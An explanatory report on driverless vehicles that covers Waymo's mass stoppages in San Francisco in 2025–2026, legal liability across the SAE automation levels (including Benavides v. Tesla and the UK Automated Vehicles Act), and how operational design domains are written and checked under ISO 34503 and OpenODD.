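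In its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first hours they had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent got to them. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up parking and recalling the cars. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

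The commission counts a stop of two minutes or more as a "stoppage event" if the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 such events in the area, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops rather than cars, and Waymo said some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve.

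In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city agency found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

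A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold about that car 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo counted two cases in which first responders moved its cars themselves, and the city counted at least four. San Francisco said its staff had probably missed many incidents because they were busy with the emergency, and that it could not cleanly separate the robotaxis' effect from that of the power cut.

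Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The timeline supports him: the cars handled dark signals for hours, and the trouble began when a company-wide rule made them wait for confirmation and there were too few people to give it. Waymo's cars also got in each other's way. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free one robotaxi before they can free the next, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

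Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It told city supervisors in March 2026 that it could increase the number of remote staff when demand rose, but it could not say how many people it had added for surges. The changes should help in another power cut, but would do less in an emergency that produces a different kind of request.

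### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

The next mass stoppage had a different cause, heavy traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. The traffic trapped Waymo cars in and around the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of cars, while one witness counted about 20 and Waymo said "several". The bridge was closed, and people nearby reported losing mobile phone service.

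Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help and stays stuck. Even with a working network, he said, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that other robotaxis lined up behind a disabled Waymo at Lake and Arguello streets instead of driving around it, and that the queue of ordinary cars behind them reached far into the Presidio.

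Some of the cars ran out of battery while they waited, and tow trucks had to take them away. A stationary electric car still powers its computers and sensors, so it can't wait for help indefinitely. The same night, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire after driving over another. Nobody was hurt. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports that Waymo blamed part of the congestion on unplanned road closures.

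### Whether a Level 4 vehicle needs people

By definition, a Level 4 system needs no person for driving or fallback. Whether this holds in practice depends on what happens when nobody answers a request for help. A Waymo car that got no reply in December stayed where it was. No remote agent had to brake or steer to prevent a crash, so in that sense the car performed its own fallback. But J3016 defines the minimal risk condition in terms of crash risk, so a car stopped in front of an ambulance may meet it while endangering a patient waiting across town.

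The confirmation checks are harder to classify. Waymo regards them as advice, but deciding whether it is safe to enter a junction is part of what J3016 calls object and event detection and response. A car that waits for a person's view on this temporarily leaves some of the judgement to them. It is hard to tell from outside how much, and Waymo says that nobody can be certain whether the car needed the assistance without an expert review of each stop. The check was a precaution if the car could have continued safely alone, even though it caused a traffic jam, but otherwise the system relied on a person for part of the driving task.

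Driverless fleets also depend on people to recover stopped cars. A taxi driver can push a broken-down car aside, talk to a firefighter or decide to leave before the roads fill up. A driverless fleet replaces its drivers with a much smaller number of agents and tow crews, and in an emergency the work can fall on public services. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that city officials and Waymo agree that the company has relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. The US regulator NHTSA has documented a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

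A Level 4 car can do most of its driving, and bring itself to a stop, without a person, but a Level 4 service still needs people to get its cars moving again. It needs the most people when roads, phone lines and emergency crews are already overloaded. California now requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco has asked the state to also require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, because stalled cars could block evacuation routes in a major earthquake.

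## Who is legally responsible at each level

The automation levels in SAE International's J3016 assign driving roles, but courts and legislators decide who pays or faces prosecution after a crash. J3016's descriptions of a Level 2 driver and a Level 3 user do not bind courts, though lawyers can cite them as evidence of what a manufacturer expected of the person in that role.

SAE and the law can describe the same person differently. Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future* quotes California law, which defines an autonomous vehicle's "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Someone asleep behind the wheel of a Level 4 car is therefore a passenger under SAE's definitions but the operator under California's.

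One crash can also lead to several kinds of legal case. Prosecutors may charge someone with a crime. An injured person may sue a driver for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) or the manufacturer under product liability law over a defect or a missing warning. In some countries, an insurer has to pay even if nobody was at fault.

### Level 2: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

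Under J3016, McGee was the driver throughout. The jury's verdict of 1 August 2025 made him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

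The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they also argued that the car was defective because it lacked a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, and geofencing software that would have stopped Autopilot from working in the area of the crash. The geofencing claim is about the operational design domain, which J3016 does not require a manufacturer to enforce in the car.

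The Chamber, a business federation that supports Tesla's appeal, replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver-assistance features, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. These points are strongest against the braking claim. Geofencing raises the separate question of whether McGee would have bent down for his phone if he had known that Autopilot was off. The Chamber also warns that the verdict acts as an "innovation tax" on safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeal court that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

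Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reported. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and on 9 November was still urging it to throw out the verdict, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

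The punitive award may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The $200 million award is 4.7 times Tesla's own share of the compensation but only 1.6 times the full $129 million, so it exceeds that limit only if the cap is based on Tesla's share. Even if Tesla wins on that point, the jury's finding that it was 33% at fault would stand, and the maker of a Level 2 feature could still share the blame with an inattentive driver.

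### Test vehicles with a safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the system to drive without a person, so the car was a Level 4 prototype. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator, Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its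 operators as contributing factors.

Only Vasquez, the safety driver, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Because of the plea and the settlement, no court ruled on how to divide blame between a safety driver and the company that designed her job. But the prosecution shows that a safety driver can face criminal charges even if the vehicle's intended automation level requires no driver.

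Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying passengers in London's first paid robotaxis on 3 September 2026. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so they too must have a licensed driver at the wheel who is legally responsible for the whole journey, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

### Level 3: what carmakers have promised to pay for

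At Level 3 the system drives, and some carmakers have offered to accept responsibility for what it does. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz told journalists that it would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while driving.

The Mercedes-Benz promise depended on the owner using the system as intended, which meant staying in the seat, awake, and taking over when asked. If Drive Pilot hit a stationary car without issuing a request to intervene, the company would be responsible. If the system issued a request and the user kept playing a game, the user could be liable. Liability would be much less clear if the user took over after three seconds and swerved into another car, because the user was driving by then but the system's limits had created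 the emergency.

National law also limits such a promise, because a company that pays damages on a customer's behalf still cannot take on a criminal conviction for them. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the person who switches on a Level 3 system remains the legal driver. That person may look away from the traffic, but must take over without delay on request, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable for injuries regardless of fault and must have insurance. A victim would therefore usually claim from the keeper's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

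### Level 4 and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates these responsibilities without using SAE's levels. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if a feature can drive it safely and legally without anyone monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes features that rely on a supervising driver, such as those at Level 2. For each authorised feature, the government must specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, in effect its operational design domain, and whether the feature needs a person who can take over, called the user-in-charge.

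| Role in the UK scheme | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company named in the authorisation | Ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so while the feature is on | Taking over when the vehicle demands it |
| No-user-in-charge operator | A licensed company that oversees journeys without a user-in-charge | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |

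The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. If the car runs a red light while the user is reading, prosecutors cannot charge the user for it. The immunity does not cover matters such as the vehicle's condition, unpaid tolls, or illegal parking when the user chooses to leave the car. Users also lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the self-driving feature runs outside its authorised places and circumstances.

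The UK Act calls a request to intervene a "transition demand", and it gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that time, and must deal safely with a user who does not respond. The user's immunity normally ends when the period does, but it continues if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover. This provides much of the protection that Inagaki and Sheridan found missing from Level 3.

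The UK scheme also covers a user who takes over promptly and then crashes. They keep their immunity if the offence results from something the car did before the handover and they then drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. The user must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time, so records of when the car issued its takeover demand and when they took over will be important evidence.

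On a journey with no user-in-charge, the people aboard are only passengers. The licensed operator deals with problems on the way, and the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, and a company that withholds information from investigators can face prosecution. Other places divide the duties differently. California can cite and restrict the operating company, Japan imposes duties on permit holders, and China's pilot cities have their own liability rules.

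Little of the British scheme was operating by late 2026. Rules allowing permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May, and a pilot scheme opened for applications a week later. According to Wong's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*, an operator needs vehicle approval, an official listing of the vehicle as self-driving and, if it carries passengers, a permit. Popa reported that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London as of 4 September. In November, LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reported that the pilot's vehicles would still have safety drivers.

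The safety standard, still a draft, requires vehicles to drive at least as well as careful and competent human drivers, and ministers plan to put it to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles, in the second half of that year. No vehicle has the necessary authorisation yet, so nobody can be a user-in-charge. From 7 January 2027, companies may use terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in marketing only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised (Simmons & Simmons, 2026, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*).

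An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires insurers to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, even without proof of negligence. The London law firm Anthony Gold argues in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that a safety driver probably takes a robotaxi outside this rule, which applies only when nobody has to monitor the car. Someone hit by one of the new London robotaxis may therefore have to prove that the driver was negligent or the car defective, which would make compensation harder to get.

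### A duty of care for the computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose a simpler rule for American states. The law would recognize a "computer driver", a legal fiction that could be negligent just as a person can. Their paper *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* sets the standard at the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Because the computer driver would have no money, the manufacturer would pay any damages.

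If an empty robotaxi runs a red light and dents a car, one way for the car's owner to win a product liability case in Florida is to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which may require experts to examine the software. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, the owner would need to show only that a careful person would have stopped. The rule's advantage over product liability may be smaller in the clearest cases, because Florida also lets a plaintiff argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman argues that product liability should keep its usual role but not be the only remedy for everyday crashes.

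Features that share the driving with a person are harder to fit into the scheme. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* defines four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets rules for when responsibility passes from machine to human. Under these rules, the human driver could not be found contributorily negligent for part of the handover, so a manufacturer could not escape liability by blaming someone who had only just taken the wheel. Takeover times vary so widely that any fixed period will be too short for some people and too long for others. Under the UK scheme, the test is instead whether the person drove reasonably in the circumstances, which is fairer in unusual cases but gives users less certainty beforehand.

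Some legal scholars doubt that the law needs to recognize a computer as a driver. Soh (2020), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, argued that courts should ask who controls the risks a vehicle creates. On his account, an automated vehicle can be under legal control even if it has no human driver, so a court could hold a company liable under existing principles.

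The human benchmark is also open to challenge. An automated car with lidar might detect a pedestrian on an unlit road whom an attentive person would miss. If it hits that pedestrian anyway, it has met the standard of a careful human driver, and the victim may have to rely on product liability instead. A fleet that crashes much less often than people do could still lose a case over a strange mistake that no attentive person would make. Elsewhere, Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving as only one of several safety criteria, alongside a lower overall risk than human drivers in comparable conditions and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

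Widen and Koopman's plan would leave liability with the states. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they argue that without a statute, replacing human drivers with equipment could shift responsibility for liability to the federal government, which regulates vehicle equipment. But unless the states adopted the same statutory text, a driverless lorry could face a different handover rule or standard of care each time it crossed a state line.

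## How an operational design domain is written down

A written domain must replace a phrase like "good weather on suitable roads" with conditions that an engineer can test, a regulator can approve and a court can apply after a crash. This is true whether a manufacturer specifies the domain or a government does so when authorising a feature under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives people writing an operational design domain a common list of conditions and some rules for combining them. ISO intends it mainly for Levels 3 and 4. Much of it comes from an earlier British specification, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020).

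### The ISO 34503 taxonomy

ISO sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place, although their state may change, so a traffic light and a bridge that opens for ships both count as scenery. Environmental conditions include the weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself. Each group divides into attributes, most of which divide further. The table gives the main branches with example values from the two documents.

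| Group | Attribute | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones | School zone, port, streets where tall buildings block satellite signals |
| Scenery | Drivable area | Motorway, local road, space shared with pedestrians; lane width; clear, blurred or missing lane markings |
| Scenery | Junctions and structures | Roundabout, crossroads, tunnel, rail crossing, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Wind in m/s, rain in mm/h, snow |
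| Environmental conditions | Particulates and light | Fog, smoke, dust; day, night, street lighting |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Mobile network, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Density, types of road user, presence of ambulances |
| Dynamic elements | Subject vehicle | Its own speed |

Khastgir suggests numerical bands for many of these. Rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. For wind, writers can use the Beaufort scale, on which a gale starts at 17.2 m/s.

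A rainfall rate means little without the period over which it was measured. If rain falls at 12 mm/h for one minute and then stops, a one-minute average puts it in the heavy band, but a ten-minute average gives 1.2 mm/h, which is light. Khastgir therefore requires writers to state the time interval and the size of the area, and warns that the rain at the vehicle's position may still be much heavier than the stated figure. ISO also lets a maker include time in the limit, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain.

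A writer may stop at any level of detail, but listing a broad attribute includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy. A maker that lists only "rainfall" has claimed that its system can drive in a cloudburst. If the system can manage only light rain, the maker has to specify light rain. Likewise, everything inside a listed zone belongs to the domain unless the writer explicitly excludes it. Writers can also add attributes that ISO left out, as long as they place them correctly in the hierarchy, justify them and provide an objective measure.

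ISO had absorbed much of PAS 1883, so BSI, the British standards body, turned the PAS into a guide to applying the international standard. The guide, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), has more examples and more on how to phrase a specification. It also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians. The scope statement for the draft, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how wind and rain vary over space and time.

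### Two real domains

Khastgir published the operational design domain of an off-road trial that the Capri project ran in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Shakeri's 2024 talk at the German Aerospace Center, *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, summarised the conditions for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot when its German speed limit was still 60 km/h.

| | Capri trial | Drive Pilot |
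|---|---|---|
| Place | Shared space in the park, no public roads | German motorways with at least two lanes |
| Speed | Not specified | Up to 60 km/h |
| Weather | Wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow | No heavy rain, snowstorms or heavy fog |
| Traffic | Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised traffic | Heavy traffic, but no "adverse traffic conditions" |
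| Other exclusions | Ice, floods, potholes, ruts, loose surfaces | Tunnels, construction sites, roads without visible lane markings |

The Capri domain is unusually precise about weather but has no entry for the vehicle's speed, although Khastgir makes speed an attribute elsewhere in the same document. The project also wrote its domain twice, as a checklist and as sentences. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the sentences allow both without a depth limit.

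Khastgir's other example, for an imaginary vehicle on public roads, has a similar mistake. It allows bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means less than two millimetres. An engineer will realise that the figure is the curvature and that the vehicle can handle bends with a radius of more than 500 m, but a computer program would not correct the error.

One advantage of sentences over checklists is that they can easily forbid a combination of conditions. In a checklist, each row has its own answer, so the writer can accept both motorways and rain but cannot easily forbid motorways in rain. The sentence version of Khastgir's example adds an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

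### Conditions that nobody listed

Shakeri's summary of Drive Pilot lists snowstorms as an excluded condition but does not mention light snow. To decide whether the system may drive in light snow, a reader must know whether conditions that the specification omits are allowed or prohibited.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes two conventions for specifying an operational design domain. A restrictive specification includes only what it lists, so a blank one allows no driving. A permissive specification includes everything except what it excludes, so a blank one allows driving anywhere, in any conditions. The names are easy to confuse because "the system may drive on motorways" sounds like a permission but belongs in a restrictive specification.

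The choice between the restrictive and permissive conventions matters most for conditions that the writer never considered. ASAM, a standards association of carmakers, suppliers, software companies and research institutes, recommends the restrictive convention as the default in a concept paper that preceded its OpenODD standard. It cites a British research project's argument that J3016 defines the domain as the conditions a system is "specifically designed" for, and nobody can specifically design a system for something they did not foresee. The permissive convention suits a system with a very wide domain, because the list of exceptions is shorter, but its gaps can be dangerous. In ASAM's example, a permissive specification leaves out lane width and so implies that an ordinary car can drive in a lane 1.5 m wide.

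The conventions also have different effects when the taxonomy grows. If an industry group adds an attribute for electric scooters, a restrictive specification excludes streets with scooters until the maker has checked that its system can handle them, while a permissive one includes those streets from the day of the update, even if no one has tested the system there.

Under the restrictive convention, any condition that isn't listed is outside the domain, but a car's software can compare only conditions that have a name and a value. For example, a Waymo car drove over a lit firework on 4 July 2026. If a taxonomy has no entry for burning objects on the road, a program that checks the conditions entry by entry will find them all acceptable. A human reader can conclude that the firework was outside the domain, but the car needs some other way to notice that something is wrong.

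### A specification that software can check

On 3 April 2025, ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, a standard for writing operational design domains in a form that computers can process. Its data model defines how a domain's attributes and rules relate to each other. A domain can be stored in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in tables such as spreadsheets, or in the language that ASAM already uses to describe test scenarios. Software can translate between these formats, so an engineer and a regulator can work on the same specification, each in the format that suits them.

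The example below is in readable pseudo-code and does not follow OpenODD's own syntax. The two speeds come from an example in ISO 34503.

```
allow only what is listed

road type:   motorway, main road
lanes:       2 or more, each at least 3.5 m wide
light:       day, night
rain:        up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over 1 minute
fog:         visibility of 500 m or more
speed:       up to 70 km/h

if rain is above 0 mm/h:   speed up to 40 km/h
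```

Suppose the car is travelling at 65 km/h on a three-lane motorway in daylight, with 3.7 m lanes, clear air and 3 mm/h of rain. It meets the first six conditions but breaks the last rule, so it is outside its domain. It can return by slowing to 40 km/h. If the rain increases to 9 mm/h, slowing down does not help, because no rule allows that much rain at any speed.

Without the rule that caps speed at 40 km/h in rain, the maker would have to allow 70 km/h in rain, cap the speed at 40 km/h on dry days too, or exclude driving in rain altogether. Rules that link attributes, such as rain and speed, let a maker write a domain that matches what its system can do.

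Such rules often come from the limits of a car's sensors. Shakeri starts from the UN regulation for Level 3 systems, which requires a car travelling at 130 km/h to have a detection range of at least 150 m ahead. He then considers how darkness affects different sets of sensors and derives the rule that a car with only cameras must not drive at 130 km/h at night. A car that also has lidar and radar might not need this rule, so two makers with the same goals can end up with different domains.

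Software can also check a machine-readable specification for mistakes. Skoglund and colleagues expressed the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 m. It has no default for the direction of travel, so every complete specification must state whether traffic drives on the left or the right. The team chose a restrictive definition and argued that careful use of default values can reproduce the effect of a permissive one.

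Software can also combine specifications. ASAM's concept paper combines a motorway domain with a limit of 130 km/h in sunshine and an urban domain with a limit of 50 km/h in sun or rain. The combined domain keeps each speed limit and its permitted weather tied to the road type, because merging them separately would permit driving at 130 km/h on urban roads in the rain.

### Designed, target and current domains

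Engineers describe the world around a system with the same attributes they use for its operational design domain. The target operational domain (TOD) covers the conditions where someone wants to deploy the system, such as a particular city with its hills, trams and winter fog. The current operational domain (COD) covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. OpenODD can express all three domains.

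Shakeri gives an example in which the road type can be motorway, regional or rural and the time can be day or night, which makes six possible combinations. If a maker designs its system for motorways by day and by night, the system's domain contains two of the six, and a car on a regional road at noon is outside it.

By comparing the designed domain with the target domain, a city can find out whether a vehicle suits it before the vehicle arrives. ASAM's concept paper works through a case:

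| | Conditions in the city | What the vehicle can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Traffic at up to 60 km/h | Drives at up to 50 km/h |
| Traffic density | Low to high | Low to medium |
| Road users | Everything except lorries | Everything except cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain |

A slower vehicle can share the road with faster traffic if it can cope with that traffic, so the difference in speeds does not by itself rule the vehicle out. But its operational design domain does not cover the city's dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there.

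In practice, a company might deploy an automated vehicle on quiet streets in fine weather even if the vehicle's designed domain doesn't cover everything there. ISO allows the target domain to be larger than the designed one if the maker takes measures against the extra risk. No specification covers everything in a real city, so ISO also calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the system crosses it. To use the fallback, the car has to compare its current domain with its designed domain while it drives, which raises separate sensing problems.

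Shakeri warns against building the target domain by adding up the conditions that vehicles have already met there. A fleet that has spent one mild winter in a city has no record of snow, so a domain built from its records will leave snow out.

### The map Waymo filed in California

A map that Waymo filed with the California Public Utilities Commission marks its deployment area in Northern California. The lighter shading is an expansion that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. Waymo labels the whole area its "Operational Design Domain", but the map reflects both where Waymo says its system is designed to drive and where a regulator allows it to.

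The designed domain is the set of conditions Waymo built its system to handle. The approved domain is the part of it in which the state lets Waymo operate, and the service area is the part of the approved domain in which Waymo currently offers rides. Waymo can shrink its service area at any time but needs the state's consent to extend the approved domain. Its approval did not change when it suspended service during the San Francisco power cut, a month after the expansion.

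People outside Waymo see mainly its service area. If the app refuses to send a car to an address, the customer cannot tell whether the address is outside the system's operational design domain, the state has not approved driving there, or Waymo has too few cars.

A boundary on a map specifies only location. Under ISO's rule for zones, everything inside the line belongs to the domain unless the writer excludes it, so a map alone would allow driving on every road, at any speed limit, at any hour and in any weather. The accompanying terms therefore have to state the road types, speeds, weather, hours and exclusions. Two companies with identical maps could still have very different authority to drive if one may use motorways at night in the rain and the other may use only side streets on dry afternoons.

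### A million combinations

A short specification can describe a very large number of situations. Ten attributes with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A simulator that spent one minute on each would need almost two years to run them all, or nearly eight years with an eleventh attribute. Real taxonomies have far more than ten attributes, many of which, such as speed and rainfall, vary continuously.

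A few rules can cover every combination of conditions without listing each one. But the maker still has to justify its claim that the system works throughout the domain. The hard cases often arise from several conditions together, and a list of attributes doesn't identify which combinations are dangerous. Khastgir tells developers to consider, for example, the joint effect of heavy rain and strong wind rather than each on its own.

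Many conditions also lack an agreed measure. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see through it, because a meaningful rate is hard to define and snow that has built up on surfaces may matter more than falling snow. Visibility is a poor guide to what the vehicle can detect because it describes human eyesight. It applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, such as ordinary cameras, and a radar may work well in fog that a camera can't penetrate. Khastgir's taxonomy also includes leaves, oil and mud on the road but has no scale for how much is too much. ISO leaves the quality of road signs for each writer to define.

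Vague entries make a domain harder to enforce. Mercedes-Benz's requirement of "visible lane markings" could mean visible to the driver or to the car's camera, and the two may differ at dusk on a wet road. ASAM wants every situation to be either inside or outside the domain. Software can always be made to give a yes or no answer, but the answer will be unreliable if the underlying measure is poor.

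### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually write the domain early in development, before anyone knows exactly how the system will behave. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can often state the range of a single parameter but find it nearly impossible to define in advance how parameters, such as weather conditions, depend on one another. They propose constructing the domain afterwards from recorded data.

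Their method treats each recorded situation that belongs in the domain as a point, with coordinates such as speed and rainfall. It gives a new situation a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each point, then combines the scores with the formula that Ferreira and Fallahi use for sensors. The new situation is inside the domain if the combined score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and situations count as close when they are within about one unit of each other after scaling. With the team's bell-shaped function, a situation one unit away from each of two recorded points scores 0.61 for each point and 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85 in total, so it is inside the domain. A situation two units away from both scores 0.14 for each and 0.25 in total, so it is outside. When the data include situations known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks the influence of nearby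 points until those situations score well below the threshold.

Christensen's method has the clearest advantage over simpler ones when conditions are linked. If a car has driven safely at 130 km/h on dry roads and at 40 km/h in heavy rain, a method that draws a straight-edged shape around the data would also include 85 km/h in moderate rain, even though the car has never driven in those conditions. Christensen's method leaves them out unless the data include similar situations.

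The team tested the method on artificial data and a case from aviation, not on cars. The method also depends on someone sorting the recorded situations correctly. If a car got through a risky situation by luck and that situation was counted as safe, the domain would expand to include it. A boundary made of thousands of overlapping curves is also much harder for a regulator to read than "no more than 40 km/h in rain", although ISO asks for definitions that people can understand. The method may be more useful for checking a written domain against experience than for replacing it.

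### Adding probabilities

A domain defines which conditions can occur but not how often they do, and test results depend heavily on those frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with software that recognises cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%, although both tests cover the whole domain. A customer in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, would get 90.7%.

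Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the taxonomy and demonstrates this on a system that detects obstacles for automatic trains. A complete table of probabilities for the ten attributes above would have more than a million entries. He instead asks for the frequency of each value on its own, which would take 40 figures, and a description of how attributes influence one another, such as summer being warmer than winter. Software calculates the remaining probabilities, and testers can then draw test cases in realistic proportions.

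The designed domain is a property of the driving system, but the probability of meeting each condition depends on where the vehicle drives. A robotaxi that moves from Phoenix to San Francisco may keep the same designed domain, but it will meet fog and steep hills far more often, so a test result from Phoenix does not carry over unless the testers reweight it for San Francisco.

Testing conditions in realistic proportions also leaves rare dangers almost untested. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 situations, a representative sample of 10,000 will probably not include it. Testers therefore still need to choose some cases deliberately, including the ones ISO calls for at the edge of the domain and beyond it, where the system should not start.

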